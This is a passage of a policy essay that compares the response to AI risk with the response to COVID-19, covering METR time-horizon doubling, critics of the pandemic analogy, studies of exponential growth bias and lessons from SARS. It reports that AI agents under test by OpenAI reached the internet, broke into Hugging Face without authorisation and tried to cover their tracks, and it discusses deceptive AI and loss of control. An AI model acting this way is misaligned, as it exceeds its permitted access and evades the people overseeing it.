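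More than six years have passed since then, and AI is now improving very fast. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in two.

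In March 2020, COVID-19 cases were doubling in a little over eight days, so a two-month delay allowed about seven doublings. At METR's rate for the length of tasks AI systems can do, seven doublings take about 25 months. By this measure, a government that spends two years deciding what to do about AI lets the problem grow about as much as governments did when they spent two months deciding how to respond to the virus. The comparison is rough, because a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, but it shows that having years to decide is less reassuring than it sounds.

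Fast progress also weakens Shah's hope that the causes of misalignment will be familiar. He was counting on systems from about two years before the point of no return to resemble the dangerous ones. The more AI changes in those two years, the more likely the later systems are to go wrong in new ways. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that there are no strict "speed limits" on AI progress, and that advanced AI will not be slow to spread once it exists. If so, governments cannot count on progress slowing to give them more time.

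Even so, governments might use a short time well if the danger gets their attention. Schubert thought there was "an element of sleepwalk bias in the AI risk debate". He criticised a story in which AI systems cause one alarming incident after another, including a man-made virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets each one as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert expected a much stronger reaction because, unlike oil spills, these harms would come from a poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year.

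In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) thought events had already strengthened Schubert's case. That year President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and many leading AI scientists had warned of extinction, while AI was still relatively harmless. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful AI systems. He worried more about badly designed rules than about having none.

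The attention has lasted longer than the policy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none was law, according to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of the measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start, enough time for five more doublings at METR's rate. Barnett's forecast could still come true, but rules adopted in 2034 might come too late to matter.

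## The case that AI should not be compared to a pandemic

Krakovna and Soares took COVID-19 as a bad sign for the response to AI, while Kulveit found some hope in it. All three assumed that people could learn something about AI from the pandemic. Other writers think a virus and a technology differ so much that lessons from one, gloomy or hopeful, will mislead people about the other. Several of them said so in February 2026, in reply to an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools.

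### Shumer's essay

In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that Fortune ran, Shumer (2026) asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Within about three weeks, everything had changed. Shumer thought the public was at the same point with AI, in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

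He was mostly predicting upheaval at work. He said he could now describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to a finished product that needed no corrections. He expected lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience soon, and cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He advised readers to pay 20 dollars a month for a good AI model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up some savings. The Fortune version does not mention AI systems escaping human control or helping anyone to build a weapon.

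The technology writer Om Malik reported in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, on om.co, that Matt Shumer's AI essay had over 75 million views on X within days, though he was sure very few people had read all of it. Critics called the essay fear-mongering and hype. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón pointed out that Shumer's company gains when people feel AI is urgent. He also thought an hour of practice a day was absurdly little if the predictions were true. Malik replied to both camps that everyone in the argument was selling something.

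### Consent, uneven harm and limits to growth

Critics mainly objected that AI does not spread the way a virus does. Pavón, who teaches AI law, argued that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability law before it changes much. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer published in Fortune, Chilson and Frazier (2026) argued that AI is a tool people choose and direct, not "a storm or an epidemic" that they must wait out.

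The need for consent is a good objection to Shumer's prediction. Before a hospital can replace staff with a better model, it has to buy the system, fit it to its records and satisfy its insurers. Individual workers may have no say in what their employer buys, but somebody has to make that decision, which takes time. Consent gives much less protection against misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't need permission from the people who depend on the grid.

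Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026) extends the objection to loss of control. It argues that an AI system needs computing power, energy, money and access rights to do any harm, and that people grant all of these. But a company that grants them can put others at risk without their agreement. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had supplied the computing power, but Hugging Face had not agreed to give the agents access. In this respect AI is more like a virus than the critics acknowledge. Viruses also spread through human choices, such as taking a flight or holding a party, and often infect people who did not make those choices.

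John Coogan, who presents the technology show TBPN, argued in *AI Is Not Covid* that it made sense to warn everybody about the virus because anyone could catch it at any time, whereas AI would affect some jobs far more than others. Surgeons, for example, might get a better deal on booking software, but their patients would still want them to operate. Coogan also noted that American employers had just added 130,000 jobs in a month, twice what economists had expected. One month's figures are weak evidence against a forecast of one to five years, however.

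COVID-19 also affected people unevenly, since it was far more dangerous to the old than to the young. Coogan's point applies only to jobs, and surgeons would be no safer than programmers if people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems.

Coogan's other argument was about growth. Shumer had written as though AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate, but infections cannot grow exponentially for ever because a virus runs out of people to infect. They follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. New infections arrive at a rate of r × N × (1 − N/K), where N is the number of people infected so far, K is the number who could ever catch the disease, and r is the early growth rate. While N is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the limit has almost no effect.

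In March 2020, with 100,000 recorded cases among roughly 8 billion people, infections would have had to double about 15 more times to reach the midpoint of the curve, where half of humanity had been infected. At the rate cases were then growing, that would have taken a little over four months. The size of the population did limit the spread, but that limit was too far off to help a government decide whether to act that week.

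A limit on AI progress would help only if AI reached it before becoming dangerous. Pavón mentioned shortages of data and diminishing returns from computing power as possible limits, but neither he nor Coogan showed that these limits would take effect in time. Coogan estimated that the energy available for AI could in principle grow by 15 orders of magnitude, or about 50 doublings. In November 2026, the length of tasks that AI systems could complete was still doubling every few months.

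Coogan expected AI's effects on ordinary life to come as a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust between them, even if AI itself did not slow down.

Chilson and Frazier also thought the comparison itself was harmful. They argued that mentioning a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, similarly worried that metaphors for AI in general, including utopian ones, can misdirect public concern and derail policy. Yet Sinha traced the alarm of September 2026 to the Hugging Face attack and to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Those events gave people reason to worry whether or not anyone had compared AI to a virus.

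### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had already developed the argument about bottlenecks much further. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They called AI "normal" because they expected it to change the world as earlier general-purpose technologies had, over decades and under human control.

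"AI as Normal Technology" divides the development and spread of AI into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms adopt those products. In the last stage, diffusion, adoption spreads through the economy as organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to find cases the doctor has missed.

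Generative AI seemed to be spreading faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was partly an illusion. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, yet it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have much more time than they had in early 2020, and more places to intervene. The two therefore opposed drastic measures and recommended resilience, which means preparing society in advance to cope with harm. Their examples included early-warning systems, better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They rejected nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences or export controls, because they thought that it would be very hard to enforce and that a flaw in one of the few permitted models could affect everyone who relied on it.

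They admitted that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. Most of the others would be useful whether or not one did.

Resilience is also roughly what pandemic experts had asked for before 2020, mostly without success. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. Their alternative to emergency measures therefore depends on the kind of early, unexciting work that governments neglected before COVID-19. Even if AI is nothing like a virus, the pandemic is relevant evidence about whether governments will do that work.

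In a September 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that AI will diffuse slowly. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems even without perfecting the systems' aims, which the two said did not "even seem particularly hard".

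"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that organisations will test a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would fail those early tests. A system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI will also help people detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, before better measurements all but ruled out an impact.

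Slow diffusion is reassuring about jobs but much less so about misuse. According to the guide, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. It is reasonable to conclude that most people's work had not changed much. But an attack needs only a few people, and even a tenth of 1 per cent of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand.

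### What changed in 2026

The Hugging Face attack posed a problem for the normal-technology view because it happened during testing. The agents were not working for a customer, so slow adoption could not have prevented it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise before companies release a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

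These are large concessions. In 2025 they expected market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. By September 2026 they wanted policymakers to make companies clearly liable for what their AI agents do, and called for urgent action because AI might soon make cyberattacks widespread.

They kept the rest of their view. They argued that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, so the problem was partly that OpenAI had not used them. They also thought the incidents supported their claim that dangerous abilities appear gradually. When the public found out about the agents, they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. People reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, as Schubert would have predicted. This is evidence against the idea that nobody will notice until it is too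 late, though a more capable system might cover its tracks better.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could also undermine this view. The 2025 guide conceded in a footnote that the view was more likely to be wrong if this happened. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was such a break with the past, though he was not very worried about it.

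*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as would previously have taken two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the company would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. That is a large effect, but self-improvement would run away only if each gain in speed led to another.

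In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported contrary evidence from a test of AI agents on open-ended research, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The three have founded an organisation that will repeat such tests as models improve. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace for society as a whole, and now say that resilience "must become central". Even if they are right, AI progress could speed up considerably inside the companies that build it, and the Hugging Face attack began inside one of those companies.

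### Comparing one feature at a time

Shumer compared two moments in public opinion, while Wei Dai compared the dangers themselves. Wei Dai listed ways in which AI differs from COVID-19 and argued that these differences make AI harder to handle. Pointing out that AI is not like a pandemic does not rebut his argument, because that is his premise.

His argument does need each feature to have the same kind of effect in both cases. If a cheap remedy helps societies respond to a virus, then the lack of one should make it harder to respond to AI. This can be true even though AI doesn't spread through close contact. Similarly, the harm from delay depends on how fast and how long a problem grows, whatever the problem is. Coogan's point about logistic curves is therefore a useful objection to one part of the comparison, but not to the others.

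Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to compare accidents with civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because the harm from an accident falls mainly on the country that allowed it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, and in many places the public turned against nuclear power. Although software and reactors have little else in common, the comparison works because it depends on where the harm falls. For that reason, it does not apply to a loss of control that spreads across borders.

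The critics' objections can also be added to Wei Dai's list. One feature of the danger is that AI needs people to build, buy and run it, which should make prevention easier, as Shah had argued. Malik rejected Shumer's comparison but liked a friend's observation that the public is watching scientists argue and change their minds about AI in real time, as it did during the pandemic. That comparison is about how people come to agree on a danger, so it could be sound even if Shumer's is not.

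The critics have a stronger case against arguments that treat the pandemic as a general test of competence. Krakovna expected the same institutions to handle both dangers, but health ministries led much of the response to COVID-19, while AI companies, their customers and the courts may matter more in the response to AI. Kulveit's hopeful examples have the same weakness. Taiwan's success at keeping out a virus is weak evidence that it could make a foreign AI company test its systems properly.

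Comparing only two dangers cannot show which of their differences explains why societies respond better to one. If AI differs from COVID-19 in five ways and governments respond to it worse, any of the five could be the reason, or several could matter only in combination. Looking at other dangers can help to separate these features. For example, the year-2000 bug got an early response although no society had been through anything quite like it, so a danger does not have to be familiar to get one.

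## Does it matter whether people can picture how the danger works?

Kulveit disputed Wei Dai's claim that the pandemic was easy to picture. He wrote that people were mildly confused about how the virus passed from one person to another, but often highly confused about how quickly the number of infections would grow. He had helped make an educational game about epidemic growth, and some policymakers reported that the game was what finally helped them understand, a year into the pandemic.

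A government needs to understand both how a virus spreads and how quickly cases can multiply. An official who knows that people catch the virus from each other can see why keeping them apart would help, but may still refuse to close anything when there are only 200 cases, unless they also realise that 200 could become 6,400 in about two weeks.

### How badly people misjudged the virus

That jump follows from a doubling time of three days, roughly the rate in the United States in late March 2020. Fifteen days contain five doublings, which multiply the number of cases by 32. Someone who expected 200 more cases every three days would predict only 1,200. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge repeated doubling as if it were growth by equal steps. They have studied it since the 1970s and found it even in people with advanced mathematical training, according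 to Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited online. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They knew there was an outbreak but underestimated its growth, by 45.7 per cent on average.

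In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, when the number was actually doubling every three days. Those who read it gave more accurate guesses and expressed more support for social distancing.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half gave a single answer, while the others worked towards it in three-day steps. Those who used steps made final forecasts 2.7 times as high and supported distancing and lockdowns more strongly. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the growth in steps.

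Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German politics students in November 2020. Students who answered without help did about as badly as the Americans, even though they had only recently left school mathematics behind and politicians had been warning them about exponential growth for months. Those who were encouraged to double the number every three days gave estimates 142 per cent higher. Unlike in the American study, only this group received the doubling rule, so the study can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the rule itself.

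The students started from 50,000 American cases on 25 March, and the correct answer for 9 April was 1.6 million. The United States had recorded fewer than half a million by then, partly because people had begun to stay at home. The correct answer was a warning in Schubert's sense, though it would have been a poor prediction.

### Why the wording matters

People predict exponential growth better from doubling times than from growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students in Switzerland a scenario in which a country has 974 cases. Some read that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and others that they were doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. Some had to estimate how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

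| Question and correct answer | Median answer, told "26 per cent a day" | Median answer, told "doubles every 3 days" | Share underestimating the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days (about 1 million) | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90 per cent and 67 per cent |
| Days until 1 million cases (30) | 30 | 30 | 42 per cent and 21 per cent |

Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 cases every day for a month gives about 8,600. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that than to a million. But when Schonger and Sele asked about time, the median student was right however the question described the growth. Students also had to judge how much the country would gain by slowing the spread to one doubling every eight days. Those who read about doubling times and answered in days gave a median of 50 days, which was correct. Those who answered in cases thought the country would avoid 82,000 infections;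 the true figure was about 984,000.

An official explaining why a lockdown is urgent should say how many days remain before hospitals fill up, rather than quote a daily percentage.

### How much this proves about the response

These experiments all measured participants' answers rather than their behaviour. Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalysed the American data and suspected that 10 to 15 per cent of participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Careless answers tended to be far too high, so they may have distorted the results. The student samples are also not typical of the general population. By early 2022, Berg and colleagues could find only about a dozen studies of how people judge the growth of infectious diseases.

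The gain in support was also narrow. In the German study, students who received help rated limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time schooling did not rise significantly. A larger study might have detected smaller effects, and most students may already have accepted masks. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suggested that limiting contact is probably the only measure that everyone understands to have a large effect on the spread. If so, realising how fast a danger grows increases support for a remedy mainly when people can also see how it would stop the danger.

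The evidence supports Kulveit against Wei Dai on one point, that COVID-19 was not especially easy to picture. Even educated people who knew how it spread misjudged its speed. It is much less clear how far this explains why many governments lost weeks in February 2020, since they had epidemiologists who could do the calculations.

### What doubles when AI improves

The best-known doubling time in AI is METR's, for the length of software task that a system completes half the time. METR calls this length the system's time horizon. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to complete the tasks, has each AI system attempt them several times, and fits a curve to the system's successes. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

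P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the system would succeed two times in three on tasks half as long as its horizon, and one time in three on tasks twice as long.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Their success rate also varies by task rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

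Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the METR update that gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The growth rate, roughly tenfold a year, seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time, but always by less than 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent error would mean growth of between eight and thirteen times a year. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

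People can easily mistake a doubling of AI's time horizon for a doubling of its ability. In February 2026, Coast FM told its audience in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One of the measure's creators also wrote for METR (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, since the remaining failures may take more effort to fix.

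The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer has to be able to check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates extrapolated from the benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than would be expected from the benchmark.

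Even a perfect measure of AI ability would not measure harm. Every case of COVID-19 is a sick person, so 32 times as many cases means roughly 32 times as many people needing hospital beds. But AI systems that can do tasks ten times as long won't necessarily do ten times as much harm. The harm might stay close to zero for years and then rise suddenly when systems become able to evade control, or good safeguards might keep it low throughout.

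The framing that worked best for the virus is hard to use for AI. Most people could understand that, at METR's rate, a 27-hour time horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over nine months. But nobody knows what time horizon would make a loss of control likely, whereas a health minister knows roughly how many patients would fill the hospitals.

### How well forecasters have done

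Forecasters have often underestimated AI, too. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests, including MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best score was about 50 per cent.

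Forecasters underestimated progress again the following year. Machine learning researchers had become more realistic, but superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had not. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most accurate predictions came from Steinhardt himself and from the combined forecasts of users of the forecasting website Metaculus. A good general record was therefore less useful than one might expect, though luck may have played a part because there were only a few tests over two years.

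*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes people's failure to take AI progress seriously to exponential growth bias, but it argues this without testing anyone. The bias does not explain the forecasters' errors very well, because test scores cannot keep doubling once they near 100 per cent, and because many AI forecasters extrapolate doublings as part of their work.

In January 2026, for example, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, correctly calculated that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI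 capabilities (again)*). METR's November result of up to 27 hours is far closer to her first forecast than to her second. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks, but her correction may have been further off than the original forecast.

Others have also expected too much of AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

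These forecasters disagreed about how fast the doubling would be. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, METR's figure was equivalent to about 110 days. The virus's doubling time also changed once people stayed at home, but an official in March 2020 who assumed it would hold for another week could see within days whether that was right. Someone who uses last year's doubling time for AI may need months to discover the error. Teaching the public how doubling works would bring them up to the level of the forecasters, who are still often wrong.

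### How people picture an AI catastrophe

People understood how the virus caused harm better than how fast the harm grew, but with AI they may find both difficult to understand. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng (2025) spent a year collecting more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans. People generally saw AI as warm and competent, and over the year the warmth implied by their metaphors rose by 41 per cent and the likeness to humans by 34 per cent. The study did not ask about catastrophe, and people can like a chatbot while fearing later AI systems. Still, someone who thinks of AI as a friendly and capable helper will not easily imagine how it could escape human control.

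Fiction provides more frightening images, but these can also mislead. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that stories about AI tend to combine autonomy, the ability to act without direction, with sentience, the ability to feel. A loss of control requires only autonomy, and a virus likewise does harm without feeling anything. People who picture the danger as a machine becoming sentient may dismiss it because they are sure that machines cannot feel.

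AI experts picture the danger in different ways. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the pressing problem was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people should look for the danger in slow damage to society rather than in rogue AI. Someone worried about unethical companies may want quite different laws from someone worried about rogue AI. Scientists argued about COVID-19 too, especially about how far it travelled through the air, but they agreed that people caught it from one another, and most of the measures against it followed from that.

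### Whether an explanation could change minds

Some evidence suggests that people become more worried when they hear the case for AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among the audience of a talk at Harvard University, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 per cent before the talk to 70 per cent after it. But these people had chosen to attend, and most were already very worried. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. The talk might have had a smaller effect on sceptics, or a larger one, since their estimates had more room to rise.

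Experts who know least about the main ideas in AI safety also tend to be the least concerned about catastrophe, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Learning the ideas may make people worry, but it is just as plausible that worried people choose to learn them, while those who think the subject is silly don't bother.

In the study by Lammers and colleagues, anyone could check the participants' guesses against the number of cases, so it was clear that the explanation had made their beliefs more accurate. The effect of a talk on AI risk can't be checked this way. The Harvard audience moved towards the speaker's view, but nobody can check whether 70 per cent is a better answer than 50. A persuasive talk from the other side might have lowered the estimate by just as much.

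Timing probably helped, too. In earlier experiments, explanations had mostly failed to correct exponential growth bias. Lammers and colleagues suspected that theirs worked because the virus was all over the news and threatened the participants personally. AI is also all over the news, but most people use it without being harmed.

Wei Dai was right that AI is harder to picture than COVID-19, but the gap is smaller than he suggested, because people were so bad at judging the speed of the virus. AI poses the same problem, since a government that plans for a steady increase will respond too late to any danger that keeps doubling. Simply helping people understand the growth is much less useful for AI, though. The German students who understood how the virus grew became keener on the one measure they could clearly connect to that growth. Voters who learn that AI time horizons grow tenfold in a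 year may well be alarmed, but they will still need someone to explain why testing a model before its release, or pausing its training, would make them safer.

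## Does earlier experience help, and can it come before an AI catastrophe?

People who have lived through a danger need less explanation of it. In late January 2020, when nearly all COVID-19 cases were in mainland China, people in places that had suffered from SARS in 2003 were already paying attention. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) compared Google searches in 178 countries and territories outside mainland China between 20 and 31 January. Searches for "SARS" were twice as common in the 28 places that had recorded SARS cases as in the other 150. In the ten places where people had died of SARS, they were about five times as common as elsewhere. People in countries without SARS experience started paying more attention to the new virus only in early March.

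Governments with SARS experience also acted sooner. Across 142 countries, governments tended to impose restrictions faster as cases rose, but in countries with SARS deaths the link between cases and closures was 115 per cent stronger for schools and 195 per cent stronger for workplaces. After WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, recorded cases per head were on average 59 per cent higher in countries without SARS deaths. Ru and colleagues added in a later version of their paper that people in countries with SARS experience followed distancing rules more closely.

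Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, compared 91 to 99 countries in each week of 2020 from late January. They used 21 pre-pandemic characteristics to predict recorded cases and deaths, then averaged the weekly results. A country one standard deviation above another in SARS experience had roughly 30 per cent fewer cases and deaths. Of the 21 characteristics, SARS experience accounted for the third-largest share of the variation in cases, after population and tourism, but it was not among the top five by size of effect.

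Chang and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Happiness ranked fourth on the same list, and happier countries had more COVID-19, but this doesn't show that making people less happy would reduce cases. At least three-quarters of the countries had no SARS cases, so the result depends on a small group, many of them neighbours in east Asia with other things in common. China alone may explain part of the result, because it had by far the most SARS cases and reported few COVID-19 cases after March 2020. In the first seven weeks, when China had most of the world's cases, countries with SARS experience did worse.

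To test other explanations, Ru and colleagues left out mainland China, allowed for how much each country traded with it, and found the same pattern among countries outside Asia alone. This makes geography a less likely explanation, though few countries outside Asia had any SARS deaths. Stronger evidence comes from following particular laws and institutions from one outbreak to the next.

### What Taiwan and South Korea changed

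SARS killed 181 people in Taiwan, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The year after the outbreak, the government set up a National Health Command Center to bring together information from central, regional and local authorities. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* describes how officials began screening passengers from Wuhan around New Year 2020 and soon revived the temperature checkpoints and border quarantine used during SARS. They activated a command centre for COVID-19 on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. By mid-May 2021, only 12 people in Taiwan had died of the disease.

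South Korea learned from its 2015 MERS outbreak. The first patient visited three hospitals before anyone suspected the disease, and five patients infected 153 of the 186 people who caught it, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022). South Korean officials concluded that they had to identify infected people much faster. They wrote a rule that let regulators approve unlicensed test kits in an emergency, and first used it in August 2016. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) describes other changes, including 30 more outbreak investigators for the health ministry and a new government power to publish where patients had been.

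The United States had an emergency rule too, and used it to authorise a COVID-19 test on the same day as South Korea, 4 February 2020. But only South Korea was soon testing on a huge scale. Kim attributes the difference to each country's earlier experience. The American rule followed the anthrax letters of 2001, when about 10,000 people may have been exposed and officials wavered over which antibiotics they should take. Later plans built on that experience and included having postal workers deliver antibiotics to people's homes within 48 hours. Nobody had designed the rule for mass testing. A faulty American test kit also made the delay worse.

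Each country was quick to do what its last emergency had required, and the United States moved ahead when vaccines arrived. American regulators quickly authorised them under the emergency rule, while South Korea's version of the rule covered only medical devices, not new vaccines or drugs.

Taiwan had a similar gap. SARS had ended without a vaccine, and in May 2021 COVID-19 spread from a quarantine hotel into a still largely unvaccinated population. Taiwan's total recorded infections rose from 1,290 before the middle of that month to 14,804 by the end of June. Taiwan still had far fewer deaths per head than the United States or Britain.

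### When experience misleads

Because SARS had mostly stayed in Asia and then died out, many Western governments wrongly assumed that COVID-19 would do the same, according to Tang, Caniza and colleagues (2022) in *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*. They were also confident because they had coped with the 2009 influenza pandemic. But symptomless spread made COVID-19 much harder to contain than SARS.

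In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) calls this belief "dangerously mistaken" and concludes that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and focused on influenza. Officials had never properly tested it, and they abandoned it once COVID-19 arrived. Britain also had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. Such a system matters less in an influenza pandemic, because influenza usually spreads too fast for tracing to keep up.

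Mainland China had more SARS cases than anywhere else, and its officials responded faster to COVID-19 than they had to SARS. The figures below come from *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021).

| Step | Days after the first known SARS case | Days after the first known COVID-19 case |
|---|---|---|
| Officials notify WHO | 87 | 26 |
| Officials tell the public | 86 in Guangdong province, 138 nationally | 23 |
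| Scientists develop a rapid test | 151 | 27 |
| National leaders form a group to direct the response | 158 | 48 |

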